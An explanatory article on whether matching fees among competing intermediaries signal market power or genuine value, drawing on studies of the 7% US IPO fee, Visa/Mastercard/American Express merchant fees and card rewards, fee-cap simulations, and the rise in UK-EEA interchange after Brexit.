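# Whether similar fees among competing intermediaries reveal market power or genuine value in AI

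## What equal fees can and cannot show

An intermediary is a firm that connects two parties to a transaction and charges one or both of them. Card networks connect shoppers with shops, app stores connect software developers with phone owners, and booking sites connect travellers with hotels. Rivals in these businesses often charge nearly the same fee. Apple and Google both took a standard 30% of app sales for years, and the published prices of several leading AI models are also close. Shops, developers and hotels usually pass at least part of these fees on to their customers, who never see them.

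Both sides in the long dispute over whether these fees are too high cite their equality as evidence. Critics take it as a sign of market power, the ability to profitably keep prices above the competitive level for a sustained period. If the firms really competed, they argue, one of them would cut its fee and take customers from the rest. Defenders reply that competition itself makes prices equal, as when two petrol stations at the same crossroads charge similar prices without anyone suspecting collusion. They add that customers keep paying because the service is worth the money. Each explanation is true of some markets, and observers cannot tell from the fees alone which one applies here.

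### Costs, markups and profits

Marginal cost is the cost of serving one more unit, such as one more card payment. The markup is the gap between price and marginal cost. Economists usually express it as a share of the price, a measure known as the Lerner index after the economist Abba Lerner:

L = (p − c)/p

The index L is a firm's markup as a share of its price, (p − c)/p, where p is the price and c is the marginal cost. A firm that charges $1 for something that costs it 40 cents to provide has a markup of 60%. In a textbook competitive market, price equals marginal cost and the index is zero. A firm that chooses its single most profitable price has L = 1/ε, where ε is the percentage of its sales it would lose by raising its price 1%. A 60% markup therefore fits a firm that would lose about 1.7% of its sales after a 1% price increase. The most profitable markup is smaller when customers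 can leave more easily.

Economic profit is the revenue left after all costs, including fixed costs (those that do not rise with each extra unit) and a normal return on capital, roughly what investors could have earned elsewhere at similar risk. A firm can have a high markup and no economic profit if the markup brings in only enough to cover its fixed costs.

Intermediaries complicate these measures because most of them work in a two-sided market, where one firm serves two groups that need each other and sets a price for each. A card network may charge shops well above the cost of serving them and give some of the money to shoppers as rewards. The markup on the whole transaction is the total both sides pay minus the total cost of serving them.

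Pass-through is the share of a change in a cost or fee that reaches the next buyer's price. If a hotel's commission rises by $10 a night and the hotel raises its room rate by $6, pass-through is 60%. Price coherence means that a seller charges buyers the same price whichever intermediary or payment method they use, as when a café charges $4 for a coffee in cash or on any card.

### Five explanations of equal fees

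Defenders of the fees attribute their similarity to competition. Rivals that buy the same inputs and run similar operations undercut one another until the price reaches cost, and since their costs match, their prices do too. If this is what happened, fees should be higher for transactions that cost more to handle, and they should rise and fall with the common cost.

Firms can also agree on a fee. Such agreements are illegal in most rich countries and hard to hide when many people take part, but they do occur. In *The Seven Percent Solution*, a study of what American companies pay banks to sell their shares, Chen and Ritter (2000) describe how dealers on the Nasdaq stock market avoided quoting prices in odd eighths of a dollar, such as $10.125, which helped keep the gap between their buying and selling prices wide. In 1998 the dealers paid $1.03 billion to settle a lawsuit.

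An agreement is unnecessary if each firm expects its rivals to answer a price cut with cuts of their own. Suppose that n identical firms share a profit of π in every period. A firm that undercuts takes the whole π once, after which the fee drops to cost for good and nobody earns anything. Undercutting then fails to pay as long as

π / (n(1 − δ)) ≥ π, or equivalently δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

where δ is the value today of a dollar that arrives next period. With two firms δ has to be at least 0.5, which is easy to satisfy. With ten it has to be at least 0.9. High fees can thus survive without any contact between the firms, most easily where there are few of them, prices are visible and sales are frequent. Economists call this implicit or tacit collusion. Chen and Ritter prefer "strategic pricing", because the usual name suggests a conspiracy and there may be none.

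Prices sometimes settle on particular numbers out of habit. Quotes in the London gold market and the interest rates that banks pay on deposits cluster at round figures, and a round percentage is easy to justify to a client who asks what others pay. Habit also makes strategic pricing easier, because rivals easily notice any departure from a customary number.

A rule or contract can also remove the reason to undercut. Suppose a booking site cuts its commission from 15% to 10%, but its hotels have signed parity clauses, which stop them from offering a lower price elsewhere. The hotels cannot reward travellers for using the cheaper site, so the site gains little from its cut. Benjamin Edelman and Julian Wright have modelled how this uniform pricing, known as price coherence, can push fees up. In American house sales, custom has had a similar effect. Sellers in many cities have long paid a commission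 of 6%, and Chen and Ritter describe how buyers' agents could see the commission offered on each house and steered clients away from houses that offered less. The custom also had a benefit, because an agent with many clients had no reason to neglect any of them.

### One fee, three different markets

The value of a service to its buyer limits how high the fee can be, but the fee could be anywhere below that limit. If a service is worth $1.50 to a user and every provider charges $1, the user gains 50 cents on each purchase. A monopolist's customers would gain too, because a monopolist also has to keep its fee below what people are willing to pay.

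The provider's costs differ across three imaginary worlds. In world A, serving one more user costs 95 cents. In world B, it costs 40 cents and there are no fixed costs. In world C, it also costs 40 cents, but fixed costs add 55 cents per transaction.

| | World A | World B | World C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee | $1.00 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| User's gain | $0.50 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Marginal cost | $0.95 | $0.40 | $0.40 |
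| Fixed cost per transaction | none | none | $0.55 |
| Markup | 5% | 60% | 60% |
| Economic profit per transaction | $0.05 | $0.60 | $0.05 |

Neither a user nor an economist who surveyed users and compared fees could tell these worlds apart. Yet a regulator's fee cap of 50 cents would affect each one differently. In world A, the provider would lose 45 cents on every sale and stop selling. In world B, it would continue with a profit of 10 cents. In world C, it would probably continue for a while because each sale would still bring in more than its marginal cost, but it would never recover its fixed costs, and nobody would pay to build the next such service.

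The markup is hard to observe from outside, and even knowing it would only distinguish world A from the other two. Telling B from C also requires knowing the fixed cost per transaction, which changes with volume. If the 55 cents stands for $55 million a year spread over 100 million transactions, doubling the volume cuts it to 27.5 cents and raises the economic profit from 5 cents to 32.5. The market has then moved a good part of the way from C to B with no change in the fee. Payment networks, app stores and developers of AI models all have large fixed costs, so growth alone can make an old fee much more profitable for them.

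The reverse also happens. A provider in world B that earns 60 cents on every sale has good reason to spend some of it on advertising, gifts or extra service to win more sales. If its rivals do the same, their accounts will soon resemble those of world C. Chen and Ritter argue that high fees lead investment banks to add services, which raises their costs to meet the fee. Thin profits are therefore weak evidence that a fee was ever necessary.

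The value of a service reliably limits its fee only where the person who chooses the service also pays for it. Under price coherence, goods cost the same however the shopper pays. The shopper picks the card but the shop pays the fee, so the fee can exceed what the card is worth to the two of them together.

### The 7% charge for taking companies public

Economists have argued for a quarter of a century over whether equal fees reveal market power in initial public offerings (IPOs), in which a company first sells shares to the public. The intermediaries are investment banks, which market the shares to investors and keep a percentage of the money raised. Chen and Ritter examined 3,203 American IPOs from 1985 to 1998. Among those that raised between $20 million and $80 million, 26% paid a fee of exactly 7% in 1985 to 1987. By 1995 to 1998, 91% did, or at least 96% after allowing for rounding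 and misclassified deals. The average fee hardly changed over the period, but most of the variation around it disappeared.

Their case that the fee is too high depends less on banks matching one another's fees than on banks charging the same percentage for different jobs. A 7 percent fee comes to $1.4 million on a $20 million offering and $5.6 million on an $80 million one, although writing a prospectus and touring the country to meet investors cost much the same for both. If fees followed costs, the percentage would fall as offerings grew, as it does when companies already on the stock market sell more shares. Risky companies would also pay more than companies that are easy to value, but in this size range they did not. Fees in other countries were about half the American level, and bankers said openly that they did not want to turn IPOs into a "commodity business".

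Chen and Ritter conclude that fees on most offerings above $30 million exceeded the competitive level, which they define as the level with no economic profit. They doubt that there was a secret agreement, because scores of people at different banks helped set fees. They think strategic pricing is the better explanation, and that it survived because companies chose a bank for its prestige and for the analysts who would follow the new shares, so a bank would have won little business by cutting its fee. Strategic pricing would also explain why offerings above $80 million mostly paid less than 7%, because a single very large deal at the full fee would tempt some bank to undercut the others. Meanwhile, the banks competed on service. The proportion of medium-sized offerings with only one managing bank fell from 37% to 4%, and each additional manager brought the company, on average, between a third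 and a half of an extra analyst.

Hansen (2001), in *Do investment banks compete in IPOs?*, found none of the usual signs of collusion. The market was not concentrated, and the number of banks that led IPOs rose from an average of 50 a year in the 1980s to 81 in the 1990s. Dealers' spreads on Nasdaq had narrowed suddenly once the research about them became public, but IPO fees showed no similar change after news broke in May 1999 that the US Justice Department was investigating the 7% fee. Roughly nine in ten of the 299 IPOs that Hansen collected from the rest of that year paid 7%. A cartel would also have had little reason to charge 7% on 258 small offerings in the 1990s, because other offerings of that size typically paid more.

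These findings are strong evidence against a secret agreement, because its members would have had every reason to stop once the investigation began. They are weaker evidence against strategic pricing, since a bank can decide not to cut its fee because it expects rivals to match the cut, without any agreement among them. New entrants were not undercutting the established banks either. According to Chen and Ritter, the two most prominent newcomers of the decade both charged 7% on medium-sized deals.

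Hansen also tested for excess profit directly, using a statistical model of offerings with other fees to estimate what each 7% offering would have paid given its size, risk and a few other traits. The 7% fee was about 0.2 percentage points below the estimate on average, but 0.4 to 0.5 points above it for offerings of $80 million to $120 million. The other fees came from the same banks in the same country, so the test would miss excess profit if those fees were also too high.

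Hansen proposes that the 7% fee is a good contract rather than a result of collusion. A fixed fee saves haggling, and it spares investors from wondering what an unusually high or low fee implies about the company. The real price then adjusts through underpricing, which is the gap between the price at which the bank sells the shares and the higher price at which they trade on the first day. Underpricing costs the company money that it could have raised. It averaged 16.5% on the 7% offerings and 10.5% on the others, so companies with identical fees were paying quite different amounts. Comparisons of headline prices can therefore mislead, whether or not the rest of the theory is right.

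American and European fees became much easier to compare after European banks adopted the American way of running an IPO, in which the bank collects orders from investors before setting the price. *Why don't U.S. issuers demand European fees for IPOs?* (Abrahamson, Jenkinson and Jones, 2010) compares 1,931 American and 914 European offerings of this type from 1998 to 2007. Among American offerings of $25 million to $100 million, 95.4% paid exactly 7%. European offerings of that size paid 4.2% on average, with wide variation. The gap of about three percentage points persisted after adjustment for the size and type of the offering, and it appeared within individual banks. Goldman Sachs charged 2.95 points less in Europe than in America, and Deutsche Bank charged 3.09 points less.

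Abrahamson and colleagues found that the higher costs bankers usually cite explain little of the gap between American and European fees. Lawyers' bills accounted for a small part. Damages from lawsuits, spread over all offerings in an earlier American sample, came to only 0.58% of the money raised. Neither networks for selling to small investors nor star analysts made a noticeable difference to American fees. Underpricing was also greater in America, by about nine percentage points, which made the higher fees harder to explain. At European fees, American companies would have saved an estimated $11.4 billion over the ten years.

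Below-cost pricing by American banks seeking a foothold in Europe probably does not explain the fee gap. American banks did discount heavily to win business there, but European banks showed the gap as well, and European fees kept falling for a decade, which is a long time to sell at a loss. Fees were available for only about half of the European offerings, and the missing data could shift the estimate somewhat but are unlikely to account for three points.

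The Justice Department dropped its investigation for lack of evidence of explicit collusion, and the banks settled a related lawsuit privately after an appeals court let it proceed in 2007. The fee persisted after both ended. Ritter (2025) reports in *IPO Statistics* that 94% of American offerings that raised $30 million to $150 million (in 2024 dollars) between 2001 and 2024 paid exactly 7% (1,011 of 1,075).

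On balance, the evidence suggests that banks kept fees above the competitive level, though no agreement to do so has been proven. Nearly all the support for this comes from the comparison with Europe and from the fact that the percentage did not fall on larger deals. The cluster at 7% adds little. Research by Sami Torstila, which Abrahamson and colleagues cite, found that IPO fees also cluster in other countries at lower levels, so banks can evidently converge on a low fee as well as a high one.

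### Evidence that separates the explanations

Better evidence comes from watching the fee when something else changes. The natural place to begin is cost. In world A, where the fee sits just above a marginal cost of 95 cents, a rise of 10 cents in every provider's marginal cost should raise the fee by about 10 cents, a pass-through of 100%. It is tempting to suppose that a firm with market power would pass on less, and that economists could therefore detect market power by measuring pass-through. The difficulty is that a monopolist's pass-through depends on the shape of demand. For a monopolist with constant marginal cost it is

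dp/dc = 1 / (2 + qP″(q)/P′(q))

where P(q) is the price at which the firm can sell a quantity q, and the fraction in the denominator describes how sharply the demand curve bends. Suppose that world B has a single provider, whose marginal cost rises from 40 to 50 cents. If demand is a straight line, its most profitable fee goes from $1 to $1.05. If demand falls off exponentially as the fee rises, the new fee is $1.10, exactly the increase that perfect competition would have produced. And if customers respond to each 1% rise in the fee with the same percentage cut in purchases at every level, the fee jumps to $1.25. All three cases start from the same fee and the same 60% markup.

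Pass-through is therefore of little use without separate evidence on demand. It also depends on which firms' costs changed and whether those costs were fixed or marginal. If only one firm's costs fall, a competitive price may not change, because the other firms' costs still determine it. A change in fixed costs need not affect any firm's fee in the short run. A fee that stays the same for years while every provider's marginal cost falls is stronger evidence of market power, since competition down to cost should have lowered it.

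The fees that new entrants charge are a second source of evidence. If newcomers match the going fee, that suggests the business is profitable and undercutting is not. Newcomers who undercut and fail are harder to interpret. In 1999 the bank W.R. Hambrecht began selling new shares by auction, and Ritter lists about twenty such offerings up to 2013, most with fees below 7% and one with a fee of 1.88%. The standard fee still survived, perhaps because companies got something from the established banks that was worth the difference, or perhaps because they cared too little about the fee for a discount to matter.

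Sometimes a government bans a contract clause or lets a fee cap lapse while costs and customers stay the same. If fees fall after a ban on parity clauses, the clauses were probably keeping them high. If fees rise when a cap lapses, as some card fees between Britain and the European Union did after Brexit, the firms had market power that the cap was restraining. This is often the clearest evidence available, but it can mislead when firms anticipate the change or replace a lost fee with a new charge, possibly on the other side of the market.

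Where nothing has changed, investigators compare prices or margins with those of other firms or markets, known as comparators. The European IPO fees are a good comparator because the same banks did nearly the same work, but few comparators are that close. Profit margins are hard to compare because firms keep their costs private, many costs are shared among several services, and a firm with high fees may have let its costs grow. A comparator may also have market power, so a fee that looks normal next to it can still be too high.

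Lastly, it helps to ask which customers can switch providers. Customers who use several competing providers at once (known as multi-homing) can shift their business to the cheaper one. In a two-sided market, one group may be much more able to do this than the other. Most people carry one phone and use the app store that came with it, so a developer who wants to reach all of them has to sell through both stores, and neither store needs a low commission to attract that developer. It is therefore worth checking whether fees vary with customers' ability to leave. General Motors paid its banks 0.75% on an IPO of $15.8 billion in 2010, and Facebook paid 1.1% on $16 billion in 2012. Some of that discount reflects economies of scale and some presumably reflects bargaining power, but the fees alone do not show how much is due to each. Comparing customers who cost the same to serve is more informative,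 although a provider with heavy fixed costs, like the one in world C, may need to charge some of them more to break even.

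## Merchant fees of the US card networks

Visa, Mastercard and American Express handle about 85% of US card payments, and each charges merchants roughly 2.25% of a credit card sale. Despite these similar fees, they compete hard for cardholders with cash back, air miles and other rewards. Merchant fees pay for those rewards, so this competition can push the fees up.

### Where the fee on a $100 purchase goes

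Wang (2024), in *Regulating Competing Payment Networks*, traces a $100 credit card purchase at a large retailer, using typical prices from about 2019. The shop receives $97.75. The other $2.25 goes to the shop's bank, which sends about $2.00 of it, called the interchange fee, to the bank that issued the shopper's card. Each bank pays about 7 cents to the network, so Visa or Mastercard collects 14 cents. The shopper's bank gives the shopper $1.45 in rewards.

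| | Receives | Passes on | Keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop's bank | $2.25 | $2.07 | $0.18 |
| Shopper's bank | $2.00 | $1.52 | $0.48 |
| Card network | $0.14 | nothing | $0.14 |
| Shopper | $1.45 | nothing | $1.45 |

Visa and Mastercard set the interchange fee and leave rewards to the issuing banks, while American Express sets both the merchant fee and the rewards. Wang treats each network and its banks as a single firm, so "networks" in the results below includes the banks.

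A markup calculated from the merchant fee alone is misleading, because the networks pay most of that fee to cardholders as rewards. Wang estimates that a Visa credit card payment costs the network 0.83% of the sale. The merchant fee is 2.25%, so the markup before rewards is 63% of the fee. The network also pays out 1.45% of the sale in rewards, about as much as the gap between fee and cost. These averages are too rough to calculate profit from, but the networks in Wang's model still earn roughly $24 billion a year.

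### How competition can raise the fee

*Price Coherence and Excessive Intermediation* (Edelman and Wright, 2015) sets out the mechanism, starting from a shop that charges everyone the same price. Suppose customers use one network's cards for a share s of the shop's sales, and the network raises its fee by $1 per purchase and gives the whole dollar to its cardholders. The shop's average cost per sale rises by s dollars, and so does its price if it passes the increase on in full.

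Each cardholder now receives an extra $1 and pays s more, for a net gain of 1 − s. Everyone else pays s more and receives nothing. With s at 0.2, each cardholder gains 80 cents per purchase and each other shopper loses 20 cents. There are four times as many other shoppers as cardholders, so the gains and losses cancel out, and the network has only moved money from other shoppers to its cardholders.

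Shoppers without the card can avoid the loss by getting it, and rival networks can keep their customers by copying the offer. If all the networks end up paying the extra dollar and every shopper carries one of their cards, prices are $1 higher, every shopper gets $1 back, and nobody has gained. Shoppers who would rather have used cash or debit are worse off, because they now use a payment method they like less to recover the price increase.

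If a network instead cuts its fee by $1 and pays for this by cutting rewards by $1, its cardholders see shop prices fall by only 20 cents. They are 80 cents worse off per purchase, which gives them a reason to switch to a rival.

This logic would fail if shops charged less to customers who use cards with lower fees, but few do. Wang reports that fewer than 5% of American transactions have a price that depends on the payment method, although such pricing is mostly legal. *The Unanticipated Costs and Consequences of Federal Reserve Regulation of Debit Card Interchange Fees* (Progressive Policy Institute, 2025) quotes Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta figures showing that in 2023 shops gave discounts on only 2.6% of debit payments and 3.6% of cash payments. Wang estimates that a typical shop gives up less than 0.2% of its profit by charging everyone the same, so a surcharge would not be worthwhile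 if it even mildly annoyed customers.

Shops could also refuse expensive cards. Edelman and Wright assume that each shopper carries only one card, so a shop that refuses it risks losing the sale. If every shopper carried cards from several networks, shops could accept only the cheapest, and the networks would have to compete on merchant fees. Theory alone therefore cannot settle whether competition raises or lowers fees, because that depends on how strongly shoppers respond to rewards, how strongly shops respond to fees, and which cards shoppers carry.

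### How shoppers and shops respond

The Durbin Amendment of 2010 capped interchange on debit cards from banks with more than $10 billion in assets. When the cap took effect in October 2011, these banks' debit interchange fell by about half. They responded by ending debit rewards, which had averaged about 0.25% of spending. The cap did not cover smaller banks, which kept their rewards. Wang compared 15 banks above the threshold with 20 below it and found that the loss of rewards reduced spending on signature debit cards by 34%. Other cuts probably caused some of that fall. Chase, for example, also stopped paying its staff bonuses for signing up debit customers.

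Wang studied a large grocer that had taken only cash and debit before it began to accept credit cards. Wang measured how much more often credit card users visited compared with other customers, and subtracted the same difference at other grocers. Visits by credit card users rose by about 15%. With that increase, accepting credit cards is profitable for any grocer with a gross margin above 20%, and the industry average was around 27%. This gain explains why a single shop finds cards so hard to refuse, but it overstates what they are worth to shops as a group, because some of the new business must have come from competing shops.

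Nearly every shop that takes credit cards accepts all three big networks, but household shopping records show that about 40% of consumers have credit cards from only one network. Among people who mainly use a Visa credit card, only half also use another network's credit card. A shop that dropped Visa would therefore risk losing many sales.

Wang combines this evidence in a model in which networks set fees and rewards, households choose up to two cards, and shops set prices and decide which cards to take. One extra basis point (0.01 percentage points) of rewards raises Visa's share of consumers by 4.4% (standard error 1.2), so a share of 20% would become about 20.9%. One extra basis point on the merchant fee reduces the share of shops that accept Visa by only 0.5% (standard error 0.05). A network that wants to grow will therefore spend its money on rewards for shoppers rather than on lower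 merchant fees.

The estimate for shops is the less reliable of the two, because Wang infers it partly by assuming that networks choose their most profitable fees. But it fits one episode that Wang did not use in the calculation. Between 2016 and 2019, American Express lowered its merchant fee by 20 basis points relative to Visa's. Before the cut, between 9% and 14% of the shops that took Visa refused American Express, and afterwards almost none did. The model predicts a drop of 12 percentage points. The episode also helps explain why the three fees are now so close. American Express cut its fee to its rivals' level to win the remaining shops, and once nearly all of them accepted its cards, it had little to gain from cutting further.

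Wang's figures are also evidence against a secret agreement between Visa and Mastercard. Colluding networks would have paid smaller rewards, unless each extra customer was extraordinarily profitable. Collusion would explain the fees and rewards on debit cards only if processing a payment cost minus 0.2% of the sale, but accounting studies put the cost between about 0.3% and 0.55%. This argument depends on Wang's estimate of how readily shoppers switch.

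### A fee cap, a merger and a new rival

Wang then uses the model to simulate three changes to the market. The first caps merchant fees on all cards at 0.3%, roughly what it costs a shop to handle cash. The second merges all the networks into one. The third adds a new credit card network with the same costs and appeal as Visa. The table gives annual changes, with standard errors in brackets. Total welfare is the combined gain of consumers, merchants and networks.

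| | Fee cap | Merger to monopoly | New network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card fee (basis points) | −194 | +17 (3) | −0.2 (0.3) |
| Credit card rewards (basis points) | −234 (4) | −95 (30) | +0.3 (2.0) |
| Total merchant fees ($bn) | −101 (4) | −54 (4) | +1.8 (1.5) |
| Total rewards ($bn) | −81 (5) | −66 (8) | +2.2 (1.9) |
| Consumers' gain ($bn) | +42 (9) | +4.8 (11.2) | +1.8 (0.9) |
| Merchants' gain ($bn) | +3.2 (1.3) | −2.4 (1.6) | 0.0 (0.1) |
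| Networks' gain ($bn) | −8 (1) | +23 (6) | −1.2 (0.4) |
| Total welfare ($bn) | +38 (10) | +25 (7) | +0.6 (0.6) |

Wang does not recommend letting the networks merge, even though a merger would raise total welfare by an estimated $25 billion. Nearly all of that gain would go to the merged network, and the gain to consumers is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. With no rivals to outbid, the merged network would cut credit card rewards by nearly a percentage point and raise the fee on each credit card sale from about 2.25% to 2.42%. Total merchant fees would fall only because many shoppers would go back to cash after losing their rewards.

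Welfare rises when a monopoly takes over because of what Wang calls credit aversion. Many people who own a credit card prefer to pay by debit, some because they fear overspending. Wang estimates that an average consumer would need rewards of 2.1% to like a Visa credit card as much as a Visa debit card. Rewards only transfer money, but the discomfort of people who use credit to collect them lowers welfare. A monopoly that cuts rewards reduces that discomfort, and so does a fee cap.

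The new network takes 10% of the market but leaves fees almost unchanged, because two effects roughly cancel in Wang's estimates. Networks compete harder for shoppers, which pushes rewards and fees up. But more people also carry cards from two networks, so shops can more safely refuse the expensive ones, which pushes fees down.

In 2004, Visa and Mastercard lost a long court battle and had to let their banks issue American Express cards. They then raised interchange fees to give the banks a reason to stay. More competition led to higher fees because the networks were competing for the banks that received the fees, not for the shops that paid them.

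Similar high fees can therefore coexist with fierce competition, and adding competitors does not necessarily lower them. The number of networks matters less than which side of the market they compete for and whether that side pays the fee.

The size of the welfare gains is less certain than their direction. Wang (2025) lowers the estimated annual gain from a fee cap to $31 billion in the latest version of *Regulating Competing Payment Networks*, within one standard error of the earlier $38 billion estimate. A cap would save the median household about $50 a year and cost high-income households $1,000, because high-income households use credit cards more and collect most of the rewards.

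### Are the benefits worth the fee?

Defenders of the fees reply that the money funds valuable services. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group, lists fraud prevention, payment security, insurance and innovation alongside rewards. The grocer's extra customers confirm that people like paying by card, and Wang found that rewards have little effect on where people shop, so convenience probably explains most of the increase. But of the $2.00 in interchange on a $100 purchase, $1.45 goes to rewards and 7 cents to the network, which leaves 48 cents for everything else.

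Card rewards benefit the people who get them, but other shoppers pay for much of that benefit. *Who Pays for Payments?* (Egan, Matvos and colleagues, 2026) estimates that interchange moves about $30 billion a year from people who use cash and debit to people who use credit cards. The transfer is a quarter smaller than it would otherwise be because card users and cash users partly shop at different stores, and because large grocers, where they do mix, pay lower fees.

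The card industry's strongest evidence against fee caps comes from the Durbin Amendment's cap on debit fees. The Electronic Payments Coalition (2026), a lobby group, cites research estimating that the amendment cost consumers a net $22 billion to $25 billion, mainly because banks charged more for current accounts. It also says that large retailers kept the savings. Independent research supports part of this. *Interchange Fees in Payment Networks*, a review by Hunt, Serfes and Zhang (2026), reports that economists found no measurable effect on petrol prices where filling stations had saved the most on debit fees, and that several studies found that bank account fees rose.

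Wang also considers the debit cap a mistake, for a different reason. The cap removed rewards from debit cards but not from credit cards, which encouraged people to pay by credit, the more expensive method. Wang estimates that loosening the cap would raise welfare by $11 billion a year (standard error $4 billion).

Wang reran the model assuming that shops keep the savings from a cap on all cards, so that consumers lose their rewards and get nothing in return. The cap still raised total welfare by $24 billion a year, but merchants received the gains and consumers ended up worse off. Whether a cap helps consumers therefore depends heavily on how much of the savings shops pass on in lower prices, and the American evidence on this is mixed.

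Wang's analysis also depends heavily on the assumption of credit aversion. If people avoided credit cards mostly because banks would not give them one, getting them to switch would do less harm than Wang supposes. But about 80% of people who prefer debit own a credit card, so that explanation is unlikely for most of them.

Other models give different answers about competition. Sujit Chakravorti and Roberto Roson, in *Platform competition in two-sided markets*, find that competition between payment networks always benefits both consumers and merchants. Hunt and colleagues point out that much of the theoretical literature leaves out the effect of card fees on shop prices, and that effect makes competition harmful in Edelman and Wright's argument. Wang's conclusion has the advantage of resting on measured responses, but it comes from one model of one country.

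A different kind of payment system might do better than another card network like Visa. The Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, opposes fee caps and points to Brazil, where digital banks built services on the Pix instant payment system and reached millions of people whom traditional banks had served badly. Wang doubts that a public system would catch on in the United States without rewards. In *Public vs. Private Payment Platforms* (2026), a model from the Bank of Canada, a private network may raise its fees when a public rival appears, which is a risk for shops that stay with the private network.

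### Why a cap might raise rewards

Hunt and colleagues, whose paper the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia published, dispute the industry's claim that lower interchange must mean lower rewards. They model a single network that sets an interchange fee i and a reward r, both as shares of the price, when a share μ of purchases goes on its cards. For every dollar that the shop keeps, shoppers pay

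cash user: 1/(1 − μi)

card user: (1 − r)/(1 − μi)

Wang's figures show what this means in practice. With a fee of 2.25%, a reward of 1.45% and 44% of spending on credit cards, a cash user pays $101.00 for every $100 that the shop keeps, and a card user pays $99.54. (The calculation treats all other spending as cash.)

The network earns i − r on each dollar of card spending. When a cap lowers i, the network can cut the reward to restore its margin, or raise the reward to attract enough extra spending to offset the lower margin. Hunt and colleagues find that a modest cap can lead the network to raise rewards if demand for goods is relatively inelastic, meaning people buy nearly as much when prices go up. If demand is more elastic, rewards fall. Card users gain in both cases. Cash users can lose in some versions of the model, because better rewards draw more people to cards, which raises μ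 and therefore the price everyone pays.

This shows that a cap could raise rewards, but in practice rewards have mostly fallen after caps. Debit rewards at large American banks disappeared after the Durbin Amendment, and credit card rewards in Australia fell after regulators capped interchange. A model with only one network also leaves out the competition for cardholders that keeps American rewards high.

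### Lawsuits and bills in 2026

American merchants have been suing Visa and Mastercard over interchange fees for 21 years. On 9 June 2026, Judge Brian Cogan in Brooklyn gave preliminary approval to a settlement that covers about 12 million merchants (Dautner, 2026, *Court approves Visa-Mastercard settlement*). The court had rejected a narrower deal in 2024. Valuations of the settlement range from $38 billion (BNN Bloomberg, 2026, *Visa, Mastercard US$38 billion swipe fee settlement wins U.S. judge's approval*) to $200 billion (Law360, *$200B Visa, Mastercard Swipe-Fee Deal Gets Initial Approval*). Retailers' lobbyists objected within hours, and analysts expected an appeal (Adams, 2026, *Why there's no end to Visa and Mastercard's fee battles with merchants*). In mid-November, Radar Digital's *Visa and Mastercard back US$ 38 billion settlement* reported that the networks were still seeking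 the court's approval.

Merchants complain that Visa and Mastercard each fix one schedule of interchange fees for all the banks that issue their cards, when those banks should be competing with one another. Wang's evidence against collusion between the two networks does not address this complaint, because the model assumes that each network and its banks act as one firm.

The Justice Department sued Visa in September 2024, accusing it of monopolising debit card processing through contracts that discourage merchants from using cheaper networks. A federal judge refused to dismiss the case in June 2025.

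The Credit Card Competition Act of 2026, a bill in Congress, would require banks with more than $100 billion in assets to put at least two networks on each credit card, according to the Office of Sen. Welch's *Credit Card Competition Act One Pager* (2026). President Trump has endorsed the bill. It was still a proposal at the end of July, according to Constantine Cannon's *Payments News Update July 31* (2026).

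In Wang's simulation, a new network has to win over shoppers with rewards. Under the bill, a network could instead win business from merchants by cutting its fee, because a shop could send a payment over the cheaper of the card's two networks. Wang concludes that competition will do little good until networks have to compete for merchants in a way like this.

Under the settlement, merchants could also refuse whole categories of card, such as premium rewards cards, and add a surcharge of up to 3% for credit, according to L.E.K. Consulting's *Finding the New Balance*. If merchants made full use of surcharges, the effect would resemble Wang's fee cap. Experience in Australia suggests they may not. Merchants there gained the right to surcharge in 2003, and a survey later found that about a quarter of consumers avoided merchants that did. Australia reversed the policy in 2026, after its central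 bank concluded that surcharges confused shoppers and no longer gave them a useful price signal.

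## The fivefold rise in card fees between the UK and Europe

Most of the American evidence on card fees comes from Wang's model. Brexit provides a more direct test, because a legal cap on fees stopped applying to one kind of payment while the same two networks kept serving the same merchants.

From December 2015, EU law capped interchange fees at 0.2% of the sale on consumer debit cards and 0.3% on consumer credit cards. The caps covered payments within and between the countries of the European Economic Area (EEA), made up of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. In January 2021, they stopped applying to payments between the EEA and Britain. In October 2021, Visa raised its rates for online payments in both directions to 1.15% on debit and 1.5% on credit. Mastercard raised its rates for British shoppers buying from EEA merchants at the same time, and in April 2022 it adopted Visa's rates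 for EEA shoppers buying from British merchants.

| Shopper's card | Merchant | Online rates in 2020 (debit / credit) | Online rates since April 2022 | Source of today's cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British | British | 0.2% / 0.3% | 0.2% / 0.3% | UK law |
| EEA | EEA | 0.2% / 0.3% | 0.2% / 0.3% | EU law |
| British | EEA | 0.2% / 0.3% | 1.15% / 1.5% | Promises to the European Commission |
| EEA | British | 0.2% / 0.3% | 1.15% / 1.5% | No cap |

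Visa and Mastercard charged identical rates both before and after the rise, so comparing the two networks would not have revealed it. Wherever a cap remains, the fee is exactly at the cap, which suggests that the old caps were holding fees down. But if a cap had held fees below cost, they would rise after it lapsed even in a competitive market. To tell whether the increase reflects market power, we need to know whether merchants could have resisted it and whether anything else had changed that would justify it.

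### What merchants could do about it

*Market review of UK-EEA consumer cross-border interchange fees* (Payment Systems Regulator, 2024) examines the fees that British merchants pay when EEA shoppers buy from them online. These purchases make up about 2.5% of card payments at British merchants. A merchant cannot refuse only EEA cards, because the networks' "Honour All Cards" rule obliges anyone who takes a network's British debit or credit cards to take its foreign ones too. Visa and Mastercard handle about 99% of payments on British cards, so refusing either network would cost most merchants far more than the higher fee does. The regulator knew of no merchant that had refused either network because of the increase.

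Amazon came closest to refusing Visa cards. In November 2021, during a wider dispute over Visa's fees, it announced that it would stop taking Visa credit cards issued in the UK. It dropped the plan two days before it was due to start, then reached a global deal with Visa. Very few merchants have that much bargaining power, and any discount Amazon won did not lower the fees that others paid.

Merchants could not avoid the higher fees by hiring a bank in Paris or Dublin, since the fee depends on where the merchant is. They could avoid them by relocating, but the card networks require a real local operation that holds permits and pays local taxes. Most of the large merchants with many EEA customers had already set one up, mainly because Brexit had made it harder to ship goods. The value of the affected payments fell by 41% between 2019 and 2021, and by much less after the fees went up. The merchants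 that remained in the UK were mostly smaller, often with a few customers in each of several countries.

Merchants would also have struggled to steer shoppers towards cheaper ways to pay. Apple Pay and Google Pay don't avoid the fees, because the payment still runs over a Visa or Mastercard card, and American Express usually costs more. Bank-transfer services such as iDEAL in the Netherlands and BLIK in Poland can be cheaper, but many of them serve a single country. A small merchant would have to install several and then persuade shoppers to use them, at the risk of losing the sale.

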